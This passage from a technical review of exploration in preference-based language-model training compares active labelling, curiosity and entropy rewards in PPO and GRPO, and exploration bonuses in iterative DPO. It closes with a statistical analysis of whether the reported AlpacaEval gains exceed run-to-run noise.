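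Leaving out the unstable combinations shows the effect of selection when training works, but preventing a collapse is also valuable. The standard deviation exceeded 10 points in six combinations with random selection and in three with APL. However, APL also collapsed when DeBERTa labelled general instructions for Llama-3.2-3B, with an average win rate of 43.9% compared with 80.7% for random selection. A stronger labeller or a lower learning rate might keep training stable with fewer resources.

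These collapses also show why win rate alone is not enough to judge label efficiency. When Gemma-2B trained on Beaver's labels, its average response shrank from 206 characters to none, and by step 500 all 16 sampled responses were empty. Its win rate according to the reward model was still above 70%, so the run would count as a success by the usual measure of label efficiency.

APL was also slow, taking 181 seconds per cycle of selection and training, compared with 9 for random selection. The experiments don't include ensembles, so they are evidence against this particular rule but provide little evidence about Thompson sampling. Later comparisons may not use the same rule. *CoAct* (2026), which proposes its own selection method, includes baselines attributed to Muldrew and colleagues, but these choose the pairs with the smallest reward gaps, whereas the original chooses the largest.

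Liu and colleagues also ran APL as a baseline for SEA. It clearly beat passive online DPO at 1 billion parameters and was almost level with it at 6.9 billion. These results agree with the gains that Muldrew and colleagues found at about 1 billion parameters, and with the lack of benefit for larger models in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels for the smallest model, APL learned quickly at first but finished below passive online DPO. An early lead with a small model is therefore weak evidence that a selection rule will save labels over a full run or with a larger model.

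## Novelty rewards added to PPO

Choosing which responses to label helps only while labelling continues. In a standard PPO pipeline, developers finish labelling and fit a reward model once, before PPO trains the language model against its scores. They can still add a reward for novelty at each step. Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this method, which they call CD-RLHF, against plain PPO. It made responses clearly more varied, but the evidence that it made them better is weak.

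### How prediction error measures novelty

PPO treats a response as a series of steps, one for each token (a word or part of a word). The reward model scores only the finished response, while the KL penalty applies to every token. CD-RLHF adds a curiosity reward $c_t$ with weight $\eta$:

$$r_t = r_t^{\mathrm{RM}} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + \eta\, c_t$$

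Here $s_t$ is the prompt plus the text so far, $a_t$ is the next token, and $r_t^{\mathrm{RM}}$ is zero until the last token. The curiosity reward comes from a small network that learns alongside the language model:

1. Take the reference model's last hidden state for the text so far, and the language model's embedding of the next token.
2. Have the small network predict the hidden state that will follow once the text includes that token.
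3. Compare the prediction with the actual hidden state and use the size of the error as the reward. If the token was the model's single most likely choice, the reward is zero.
4. Train the small network to reduce its error, so that contexts it has often seen earn less.

Only about 20% of tokens fall outside the model's top choice and can earn the reward.

Prediction error depends on what the model has written during training, not on what people have labelled. A phrase can have a high prediction error even if the reward model was trained on hundreds of similar examples. The reward-model ensembles used to choose pairs come closer to measuring what matters, which is how uncertain a response's reward remains given the labels.

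Sun and colleagues also normalize the curiosity reward by subtracting its mean and dividing by its spread. This stabilizes training, but it also means the reward needn't fade as the network learns. If all the errors shrink by half, dividing by their standard deviation restores the original scale. (The printed formula divides by the variance, which would make the reward grow.)

### Why an entropy bonus is different

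PPO implementations often include an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over several tokens. The bonus does not depend on what the model has tried before. Suppose a model can open its answer in two ways. An even split has the maximum entropy, 0.69, so it earns the same bonus at the start of training as after a million samples of each opening. A true novelty reward would be almost zero by then, and the choice between the openings would depend on the reward model and the KL penalty.

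The KL penalty already contains an entropy bonus, as its definition shows:

$$-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta\, H(\pi) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The entropy term $H(\pi)$ in the penalty favors variety, and the other term keeps the model near its reference by discouraging text to which the reference model assigns low probability. A separate entropy bonus therefore strengthens only the entropy term.

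Separate entropy bonuses have had discouraging results in RLHF. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) advises against them after finding that a 10% change in one clipping threshold made training collapse. *Token-Level Policy Optimization* (2026) cites several studies that found minimal or ambiguous benefits, and treats the effect on language models as an open question.

### CD-RLHF's effect on variety and reward

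Sun and colleagues trained four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on TL;DR summarization and the general instructions in UltraFeedback. They used 20% of the data for supervised training, 40% for the reward model and the rest for PPO. The plain PPO runs used the same reward model. They then sampled ten responses to each of 2,000 held-out prompts.

Each cell in the table lists plain PPO first and CD-RLHF second. The variety score combines the shares of one- to five-token sequences that are unique within the ten responses. The reward is the average score from the reward model used in training.

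| Task and model | Variety of wording | Change in variety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Gemma-2B | 0.213 / 0.284 | +33% | 0.90 / 0.95 |
| TL;DR, Gemma-7B | 0.118 / 0.136 | +15% | 2.02 / 2.02 |
| TL;DR, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.172 / 0.242 | +40% | 1.14 / 1.17 |
| TL;DR, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.228 / 0.292 | +28% | 3.33 / 3.49 |
| UltraFeedback, Gemma-2B | 0.169 / 0.190 | +13% | −1.01 / −0.90 |
| UltraFeedback, Gemma-7B | 0.235 / 0.265 | +13% | 0.63 / 0.62 |
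| UltraFeedback, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.168 / 0.183 | +9% | 1.00 / 0.97 |
| UltraFeedback, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.181 / 0.222 | +23% | 1.35 / 1.43 |

Variety rose in all eight comparisons. On TL;DR, PPO had removed much of the variety of the supervised models, and CD-RLHF recovered 8% to 51% of what was lost. Similarity in meaning, measured with sentence embeddings, fell by only 2% to 6%. The two measures have different scales, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but the paper's examples also suggest that the model varies its details and phrasing more than its main point.

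CD-RLHF's reward was 0.05 higher on average than plain PPO's, which under the Bradley-Terry model corresponds to winning about 51% of comparisons. Plain PPO achieved 95% of CD-RLHF's gain over the supervised models.

The paper's most prominent win rates also measure variety. GPT-4 compared sets of ten responses to each of 50 prompts and judged CD-RLHF's set more diverse in 46% to 58% of cases on TL;DR and 62% on average on UltraFeedback. Human raters, who saw five responses per model to each of 25 prompts, also found CD-RLHF's responses more diverse. These results don't show that a user would prefer a single response from CD-RLHF.

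### Whether the responses improved

Direct evidence on quality is limited. In one test with Llama-3.2-3B on TL;DR, GPT-4 picked CD-RLHF's summary for 27 prompts and plain PPO's for 23. If the two models were equally good, CD-RLHF would still lead by at least this much about one time in three. Each summary was the one the reward model scored highest out of ten samples, which favors the model with more varied samples.

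The MT-Bench results are more favorable. The models trained on UltraFeedback gained 0.33 points with Gemma-2B, 0.21 with Gemma-7B, 0.47 with Llama-3.2-1B and 0.10 with Llama-3.2-3B. All four would improve by chance one time in 16, but MT-Bench is noisy and Sun and colleagues report no repeated training runs. They claim better quality than ordinary RLHF on MT-Bench, but only comparable quality overall. So variety improved, and quality stayed about the same or rose slightly.

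CD-RLHF may also learn faster than plain PPO. With Gemma-2B on TL;DR, it reached a comparable reward after 2,500 steps, whereas PPO took all 4,640. Exploration could plausibly speed up optimization even without new labels, but the evidence here is one pair of training curves.

The ablations raise some doubt about whether novelty causes the gain in variety. When Sun and colleagues withheld the curiosity reward from the ten most likely tokens instead of only the top one, 68% of the gain remained. The reward then applied only to quite unlikely tokens, so a fixed bonus for such tokens might have worked nearly as well. But extending the reward to every token gave similar variety, so prediction error probably has some effect without the filter. That version lowered the reward model's score from 0.95 to 0.88, slightly below plain PPO. A control that replaced prediction error with a constant bonus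 would separate the effect of novelty from that of randomness.

A discovery bonus should fade once the model has tried the alternatives, letting it settle on the best one. But CD-RLHF's final models still produce more varied outputs than PPO's, so the curiosity reward probably acts as a permanent reward for variety. This may be useful for brainstorming or fiction, but it isn't the benefit that optimism is meant to provide.

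### The problem with a fixed reward model

Optimistic exploration needs new labels to correct overestimated rewards. With a fixed reward model, an overrated response keeps its high score no matter how often the language model generates it. Methods that keep collecting labels, such as those of Dwaracherla et al. and Li et al., can correct these errors.

A fixed reward model and KL coefficient also determine the best policy in advance, through the same closed-form solution that DPO uses. Exploration can help PPO get closer to that policy, for instance by finding a high-scoring kind of response that ordinary sampling would miss, but it can't reveal that people would have preferred something else. A novelty bonus that never fades changes the objective, so the best policy changes too.

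A reward model is also most likely to give inaccurate scores to unusual responses. Suppose 100 ordinary responses and 100 unusual ones are all equally good, but the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 for the ordinary ones and 1 for the unusual ones. On average, the highest-scoring ordinary response is overrated by 0.5 and the highest-scoring unusual one by 2.5. A model trained on these scores would learn to write the unusual one. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that such responses become more common as training proceeds, and proposes a method that steers the model away from them.

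Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, replaced the KL penalty with an entropy reward under a fixed reward model. They trained Pythia models on TL;DR with RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO that compares each response with others to the same prompt. At 2.8 billion parameters, every entropy weight led to over-optimization, in which the model exploits errors in the reward model, and none of the resulting models beat the supervised model. The KL-penalized version stayed stable at a learning rate at least ten times higher.

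At 1 billion parameters, the entropy reward with a low learning rate gave stable training and better summaries, but so did the same setup without the entropy reward. Rising entropy coincided with over-optimization. Penalizing entropy instead prevented over-optimization at 1 billion parameters but not at 2.8 billion. These results show that rewarding entropy is a poor safeguard against errors in the reward model, but they come from single runs, and because the entropy reward replaced the KL penalty, they don't show what it would do alongside one.

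The closest test of prediction error itself treats it as a warning sign and subtracts it from the reward. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to predict a reward model's hidden states on typical responses, then used the network's error as the penalty. For each problem, they sampled 512 answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and kept the one with the best score. The table shows how often that answer was correct. They used correctness only to evaluate the result.

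| Rule for choosing the answer | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Highest reward minus prediction error | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Lowest prediction error, ignoring the reward | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

Penalizing novelty helped on all three benchmarks, so this reward model overrated unusual answers. The reward model was also weak, since ignoring it worked best on two of the benchmarks. A better one might make novelty less risky. Choosing among finished answers also differs from PPO, which changes the model and limits the change with a KL penalty. Still, Yu and colleagues show that the quantity CD-RLHF rewards can identify the responses whose scores are least reliable.

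The features that the network predicts also matter. In Yu and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, the best accuracy with 512 answers was 81.0% with the reward model's features and 74.9% with random features. CD-RLHF predicts the reference model's hidden states, so its curiosity reward may be less closely tied to the reward model's errors.

### Diversity rewards in other policy-gradient methods

A larger comparison uses GRPO, a policy-gradient method that scores each response relative to a group of responses to the same prompt. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) multiply the reward model's score by a response's diversity, the share of the other responses in its group that differ from it in meaning. In a group of eight, a response that matches five of the others keeps two sevenths of its score. Their method, Darling, rewards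 variety within the current group and keeps no record of earlier training, so in this respect it resembles an entropy bonus more than a novelty reward.

With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a fixed reward model, Darling raised the LC win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from GRPO's 48.7% to 55.2%. But Darling also stops dividing rewards by their standard deviation within each group, a change that helps GRPO too. The matched comparisons give a smaller effect:

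| Reward scaling | GRPO | With diversity reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by standard deviation | 48.74 | 51.64 | +2.90 |
| Not divided | 52.57 | 55.15 | +2.58 |

The gain of 2.6 to 2.9 points is similar to the gains reported for bonuses in DPO, but it is based on one training run per method. It also didn't extend to Arena-Hard's hard prompts, where Darling scored 31.1% and standard GRPO 33.9%, although their margins of error overlap. At 70 billion parameters, Darling's LC win rate was 7.1 points higher, but that comparison again includes the change in scaling.

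*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) reports a later run of Darling on the same 8-billion-parameter model. Darling did not improve on GRPO in general measures of quality and diversity, but it improved on both when the measures were adapted to each type of task.

Other experiments also emphasize diversity. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) reports more diverse responses with quality competitive with RLHF. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) reports better role-play than PPO or GRPO, but it changes the preference reward as well as adding a diversity reward. Its ablation shows that optimizing for diversity can somewhat reduce general response quality.

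There is much less evidence for PPO than for DPO. Published studies compare at least seven exploration bonuses for DPO with a version that has no bonus, and Li and colleagues repeated some of their runs five times. For PPO with preference-based rewards, CD-RLHF appears to be the only novelty reward with a matched comparison on general language tasks, and it comes from one team. Much of the recent work on exploration in policy-gradient training deals with problems that have checkable answers. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists more than a dozen such studies.

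None of these PPO or GRPO experiments measures whether a novelty reward reduces the number of preference labels needed, because both arms use a fixed reward model. To test this directly, researchers would label some of the responses from each arm, refit the reward model and continue training, using the same number of new labels for PPO with and without the novelty reward.

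## How much of the online gain remains without exploration

On AlpacaEval 2.0, plain iterative DPO achieves 75% to 96% of the exploring version's improvement over the starting model. The share falls to around half when counting only improvement after the first round, because exploration cannot affect the data before then. Both figures are imprecise because the differences they are based on are about as large as the variation between repeated training runs.

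### The differences side by side

The table lists final LC win rates. The last column divides plain DPO's gain over the starting model by the exploring version's gain.

| Method and starting model | Start | Plain DPO | With exploration | Difference | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELM, Zephyr-7B | 8.01 | 22.19 | 24.25 | +2.06 | 87% |
| SELM, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.92 | 33.17 | 34.67 | +1.50 | 87% |
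| XPO, Llama-3-8B-SFT | 9.08 | 27.33 | 29.35 | +2.02 | 90% |
| XPO, as run by Chen and colleagues | 10.22 | 36.10 | 38.23 | +2.13 | 92% |
| SE-POPO, Llama-3-8B-SFT | 10.22 | 36.10 | 40.12 | +4.02 | 87% |
| DEPO, Llama-3-8B-SFT | 10.22 | 36.14 | 41.56 | +5.42 | 83% |
| COPO, Zephyr-7B | 8.01 | 22.19 | 26.91 | +4.72 | 75% |
| COPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.92 | 33.17 | 35.54 | +2.37 | 81% |
| GEB, average of three versions, Llama-3-8B-SFT | 9 to 10 | 25.72 | 26.42 | +0.70 | 96% |

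The starting score of 10.22 comes from *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the DEPO paper. The GEB row uses the starting score from the other experiments on what appears to be the same model.

The lowest shares come from the least controlled comparisons. COPO's arms differ in training setup as well as in the exploration bonus, and DEPO's baseline scores may come partly from an earlier paper. Without those three rows, plain DPO retains 87% to 96% of the online gain.

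Li and colleagues scored their rerun of SELM, XPO and VPO on other prompts, where the average difference from plain DPO was close to zero, so plain DPO kept essentially the whole gain. Their five-run comparison of GEB uses win rates against the starting model. Counting gains from 50%, the score the starting model would get against itself, plain DPO retains 92% of GEB's gain on Mistral and 94% on Llama-3.

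Plain DPO scores also vary between experiments by far more than the differences in the table. In three experiments, three rounds of plain DPO from apparently the same Llama-3-8B-SFT model reached 25.72%, 27.33% and about 36.1%. The experiments used different reward or preference models as oracles and differed in other parts of the setup. The spread is over 10 points, about five times the typical gain from a bonus, and the best plain baseline beats the original XPO model by almost 7 points. A developer who wants a better chat model may therefore gain more from improving the rest of the pipeline than from adding a bonus.

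### Why the starting point changes the share

The difference between the two arms is the same for any starting point, but the total gain that includes it is smaller when measured from a later one.

| Gain counted from | SELM, Zephyr | SELM, Llama-3 | XPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting model | 87% | 87% | 90% |
| The model after one pass of ordinary DPO | 77% | not applicable | not applicable |
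| Each arm's score after round one | 45% | 64% | 56% |

Both Zephyr arms begin with the same pass of ordinary DPO. Excluding the gain from that pass reduces plain DPO's gain from 14.18 to 6.78 points and SELM's from 16.24 to 8.84, so plain DPO's gain falls from 87% to 77% of SELM's.

Exploration could improve the training data only after round one. Over the remaining two rounds, plain DPO gained 1.66 points on Zephyr, while SELM gained 3.73.

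Someone choosing a whole training procedure can measure gains relative to the starting model, and by that measure plain DPO delivers most of the benefit. The last row is more relevant to someone who already runs iterative DPO and is deciding whether to add a bonus to later rounds. But its percentages are based on gains of only 2 to 7 points, so noise affects them most.

The online advantage is the gain over an offline arm with the same number of labels, and none of these starting points is exactly that arm. The Zephyr model, at 15.41%, comes close, but it had trained on only one third of the prompts. If offline training on all the data reached 18%, plain online DPO would retain 67% of the advantage, and if it reached 20%, 52%. Zhang and colleagues ran something close to this offline arm, updating the reference model in each round but keeping the original preference pairs. They concluded that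 new data was necessary, so their version presumably scored below plain online DPO's 22.19%.

Where online training outperforms offline training by a wide margin, an exploration bonus makes up a small part of the total gain. Lanchantin and colleagues found a 30-point gap between the two. If a bonus had added another 2 to 5 points, online training without the bonus would still have achieved 86% to 94% of the total gain.

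These shares are also valid only if the starting model and the trained models were evaluated the same way. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores 22.92% in Zhang and colleagues' results and 32.58% in those of Xie and colleagues, who ran their own evaluation. Both used the same public weights, so the gap of almost 10 points must come from the evaluation. If Zhang and colleagues' trained models had gone through an evaluation like Xie and colleagues' and the starting model had not, plain DPO's real gain would be 0.59 points and SELM's 2.09. Plain DPO would then account for 28% of SELM's gain, not 87%. The 1.50-point difference between SELM and plain DPO would remain, since both trained models would have been evaluated with the same settings.

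### The opponent changes the size of the difference

SE-POPO's gain is 4.02 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 but 1.12 when the training oracle judges responses to the same prompts. Most of this gap comes from the difference in opponents rather than disagreement between the judges. The opponent is a strong GPT-4 model in AlpacaEval and apparently the starting model in the other test. Plain DPO already wins 91% of comparisons in that easier test, which leaves little room for improvement.

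Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of a win, $\log\frac{w}{1-w}$ for a win rate $w$, equal the difference in reward between the two responses when that difference is the same for every prompt. The change in log-odds from one model to another therefore doesn't depend on the opponent, so gains measured against different opponents can be compared. The change from plain DPO to the exploring model also predicts the exploring model's win rate against plain DPO.

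| Comparison | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds | Implied win rate against plain DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELM, Llama-3, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 1.50 | 0.07 | 51.7% |
| XPO, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 2.02 | 0.10 | 52.5% |
| SELM, Zephyr, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 2.06 | 0.12 | 52.9% |
| SE-POPO, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 4.02 | 0.17 | 54.3% |
| SE-POPO, same prompts, oracle as judge | 1.12 | 0.15 | 53.7% |
| DEPO, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 5.42 | 0.23 | 55.7% |
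| DEPO, same prompts, oracle as judge | 1.6 | 0.22 | 55.4% |

The two judges give similar results on this scale. At an implied win rate of 52.5%, a user who compared XPO with plain DPO 40 times would prefer XPO about 21 times. These conversions are rough because real rewards vary between prompts and AlpacaEval adjusts its scores for length.

Measuring gains in log-odds also raises the retained shares slightly, because a percentage point is a larger change in log-odds near 10% than near 30%. Plain DPO retains 93% of XPO's gain over the starting model, 91% of SELM's on Zephyr and 88% of DEPO's.

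### Whether two points exceed the noise

AlpacaEval has 805 prompts. If a model wins 30% of them, the standard error from the choice of prompts is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{805}} \approx 0.016$$

or 1.6 points. For two models tested on separate sets of prompts, the error in the difference would be 2.3 points. Both arms answer the same prompts, however, so a prompt that is hard for both doesn't affect the comparison. A two-point lead means winning about 16 more prompts. If the two models get different verdicts on a fifth of the prompts, the standard error of the difference is 1.6 points, and if they differ on a tenth, it is 1.1. A two-point lead is then between 1.3 and 1.8 standard errors.

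More prompts would reduce this error but not the variation between training runs. Xie and colleagues warn of 3-to-4-point shifts between seeds but don't say how many runs they based this on. Five runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points would typically span 3.5 points from lowest to highest.

Li and colleagues provide better data. They repeated 24 combinations of method, model and penalty five times each, and the standard deviation of the win rate ranged from 0.48 to 1.32 points, with a pooled value of 0.9. They averaged over 64 responses per prompt, which removes most of the noise from sampling responses, whereas AlpacaEval uses one. If half the variation in AlpacaEval's verdicts comes from which response the model happens to write, that adds about 1.1 points of error and brings the total standard deviation to about 1.4. So 1.5 points is a reasonable guess for AlpacaEval, at least when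 training is stable. The variation can be much larger when training is unstable, as in *Random Is Hard to Beat*.

With a standard deviation of $s$ per run, detecting a true difference $\delta$ with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level takes about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, s^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs per arm. For $s = 1.5$ and $\delta = 2$, that is about nine, or ten with a correction for small samples. A one-point difference would need about 36. Most experiments in the first table appear to have used one run per arm.

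A single comparison is therefore weak evidence. The exploring arm would come out ahead 83% of the time if exploration truly added two points, and half the time if it added nothing. The two original SELM comparisons and the original XPO comparison show an average gain of 1.86 points, with a standard error of about 1.2 if each score comes from one training run. The 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 4.3 points, so the true effect could be zero or twice as large as reported.

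The three gains lie within 0.56 points of each other, which is surprisingly close. If each run had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, three independent differences would be this close only about 2% of the time. Runs may vary less than Xie and colleagues' warning suggests, which would make the gains more credible. SELM's scores would also vary less if the three runs that Zhang and colleagues averaged were complete training runs. If neither is true, the agreement is probably a coincidence.

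Other measures of the same models agree less well. Without the length adjustment, SELM's lead on AlpacaEval falls from 2.06 to 1.17 points on Zephyr and rises from 1.50 to 2.60 on Llama-3, so Llama-3 appears to benefit more instead of Zephyr. SELM's lead on MT-Bench comes entirely from the second turn of each conversation. On the first turn, plain DPO scored higher, by 0.11 points on Zephyr and 0.07 on Llama-3. The first-turn result is odd because SELM trained only on single-turn conversations, and it doesn't support SELM's lead on AlpacaEval, which is also single-turn.

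### Tuning the bonus and choosing the round

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, picking the best of five equally good bonus weights adds about 1.7 points by luck. This is a serious problem for SE-POPO's 4.02-point gain, because Chen and colleagues chose the method's bonus weight using AlpacaEval, the same benchmark on which they measured the gain.

SELM's selection was cleaner because it used held-out prompts rather than AlpacaEval. Some luck could still carry over if a run that happens to score well on those prompts also does well on AlpacaEval.

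SELM took its other settings from the grid search for plain DPO. Batch size mattered a great deal in that search, and the best value was 256 for Zephyr and 128 for Llama-3. If Zhang and colleagues chose these settings by benchmark score, plain DPO's result is also partly due to luck, and the reported difference may understate the benefit of the bonus.

For other models, they recommend a bonus weight of 0.005 or 0.001 and say that performance is not very sensitive to the choice. This advice is harder to reconcile with their results, because on a Llama model the recommended weights would be 10 to 50 times larger than the one used for the published gain.

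The DEPO paper compares four weights for its exploration bonus on the same two evaluation sets as its main results, and the default weight did best on both. Averaged over all four weights, DEPO's win rate was 73.05% on prompts from the training distribution and 91.0% on the AlpacaEval prompts, against 72.5% and 91.2% for plain DPO. DEPO's lead of 1.6 points on each set at the default weight therefore shrinks to 0.55 points on the first and becomes a deficit of 0.2 points on the second. The average understates how well DEPO would do in practice, since a sensible user would avoid weights that are clearly too large or small, but it indicates what the bonus might do on a new task before tuning.

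The share of the gain retained also depends on which checkpoints are compared. Using the best checkpoint from each Llama-3 arm, plain DPO retains 94% of SELM's gain, compared with 87% at the end of round three. In the XPO experiment, both arms had their best chat scores in the last round, so comparing the best checkpoints gives the same result as comparing the final ones.

### Shared biases of the oracle and the judge

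When the training oracle also judges the final models, responses that exploit its errors score higher in both training and evaluation. This bias cancels out between models trained with and without exploration only if both exploit the oracle equally. Exploration could make the bias worse by finding more unusual responses that the oracle overrates, which would be scored as improvements.

An independent judge helps test whether gains come only from errors peculiar to the oracle, and the close agreement in log-odds for SE-POPO and DEPO is some evidence that theirs don't. But two judges can share a bias, such as one toward long answers, and SE-POPO's responses were about 4% longer than plain DPO's. AlpacaEval's LC score corrects for length, but the oracle's win rate doesn't.

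Xie and colleagues defend AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard by noting that their results agree or correlate at roughly 90% with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. This supports using the benchmarks to compare very different systems. It is little evidence that they can separate two versions of one model that differ by two points, because a benchmark can rank dozens of systems almost perfectly and still order nearly equal ones at random.

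### Chat, academic tests and checkable tasks

| Kind of test | Comparison with plain DPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Hard chat prompts | XPO on Arena-Hard | +2.3 |
| Two-turn chat, scored 1 to 10 | SELM on MT-Bench, Zephyr and Llama-3 | +0.15 and +0.07 |
| Academic tests after chat training | XPO, nine tests | +0.14 |
| Academic tests after chat training | SELM, six tests, Zephyr and Llama-3 | +0.5 and +0.2 |
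| Academic tests after chat training | SE-POPO, nine tests | −0.04 |
| Academic tests after chat training | DEPO, four tests | +0.66 |
| Programming, trained on test results | DEPO on easy, medium and hard problems | +4.9, +4.3 and +1.0 |
| Hard mathematics, trained on a verifier | GEB, success within 16 attempts | +3.0 to +8.0 |

The academic differences are all below 0.7 points. Training on chat prompts isn't meant to teach science or arithmetic, so these tests mainly show whether a method damages existing abilities. DEPO's average lead comes almost entirely from GSM8K and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On GPQA, the starting model scored 32.40%, plain DPO 31.24% and DEPO 32.50%, so DEPO avoided DPO's loss but added little knowledge.

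The largest differences come from tasks where a program checks the answer. In the DEPO programming experiment, plain DPO improved on the starting model by 1.5 points on easy problems, and DEPO improved on it by 6.4. Plain DPO retained 23% of DEPO's gain on those problems and 64% on the hard ones. The results on medium problems are difficult to interpret because the starting model's printed score of 3.8%, which may be a misprint, is lower than its 6.9% on hard problems.

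The type of bonus made a large difference in this experiment. XPO led plain DPO by only 0.7 to 0.8 points at each level of difficulty, and SE-POPO led it by 0.5 to 0.6. Checkable answers alone therefore don't guarantee a large benefit from exploration. The GEB mathematics results also lack a starting score, so they show a large difference but not what share of the online gain plain DPO would retain.

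### Model sizes and human labels

Most of the evidence comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and other models supply the labels.

| Method | Model sizes, in billions of parameters | Labels or rewards in training |
|---|---|---|
| SELM | 7 and 8 | PairRM, with 0.4 billion parameters |
| COPO | 7 and 8 | PairRM, and in one test ArmoRM |
| XPO | 8 | A preference model with 8 billion parameters |
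| SE-POPO | 8 | A reward model |
| DEPO | 7 and 8 | Program tests at 7, a reward model at 8 |
| GEB | 7 and 8 | A reward model, and a verifier for hard mathematics |
| SEA | 1, 2.8 and 6.9 | A reward model, and in one test GPT-4o-mini |
| Infomax with a model that learns | 9 | A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| CD-RLHF, with PPO | 1 to 7 | A fixed reward model |
| Darling, with GRPO | 8 and 70 | A fixed reward model |

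Only Darling's larger experiment uses a model with more than 10 billion parameters. Since Darling rewards variety rather than uncertainty about preferences, that experiment can't show whether an optimistic bonus in DPO would help a model of that size.

It is also unclear in theory whether exploration adds more or less as models get stronger. A stronger model may already produce good answers to ordinary prompts, leaving less for exploration to find. But developers also give stronger models harder tasks, on which good answers may be just as rare. The existing results show no clear trend. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, XPO lost its slight lead over passive online DPO at the larger model sizes, but XPO's settings came from a different kind of pipeline.

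None of the experiments in the table had people label new responses during training. This could matter because one label is enough to settle a comparison when it comes from an oracle that always prefers the higher-scoring response. If people choose the better response 75% of the time, it takes nine votes for the majority to be right with 95% probability. One wrong label could then make a model stop producing a promising kind of response, and an exploration bonus might help by making the model try it again. The same noise also makes each exploratory comparison less informative, so more of the label budget would go to rare responses that turn out to be poor.

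Human labels would also remove errors specific to a reward model. This could make exploration more valuable, because people could recognize good answers that a reward model underrates, but it could also eliminate gains that depend on answers the reward model overrates. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would need to run plain DPO and an exploring version with the same number of human labels, then have different people judge the final models.
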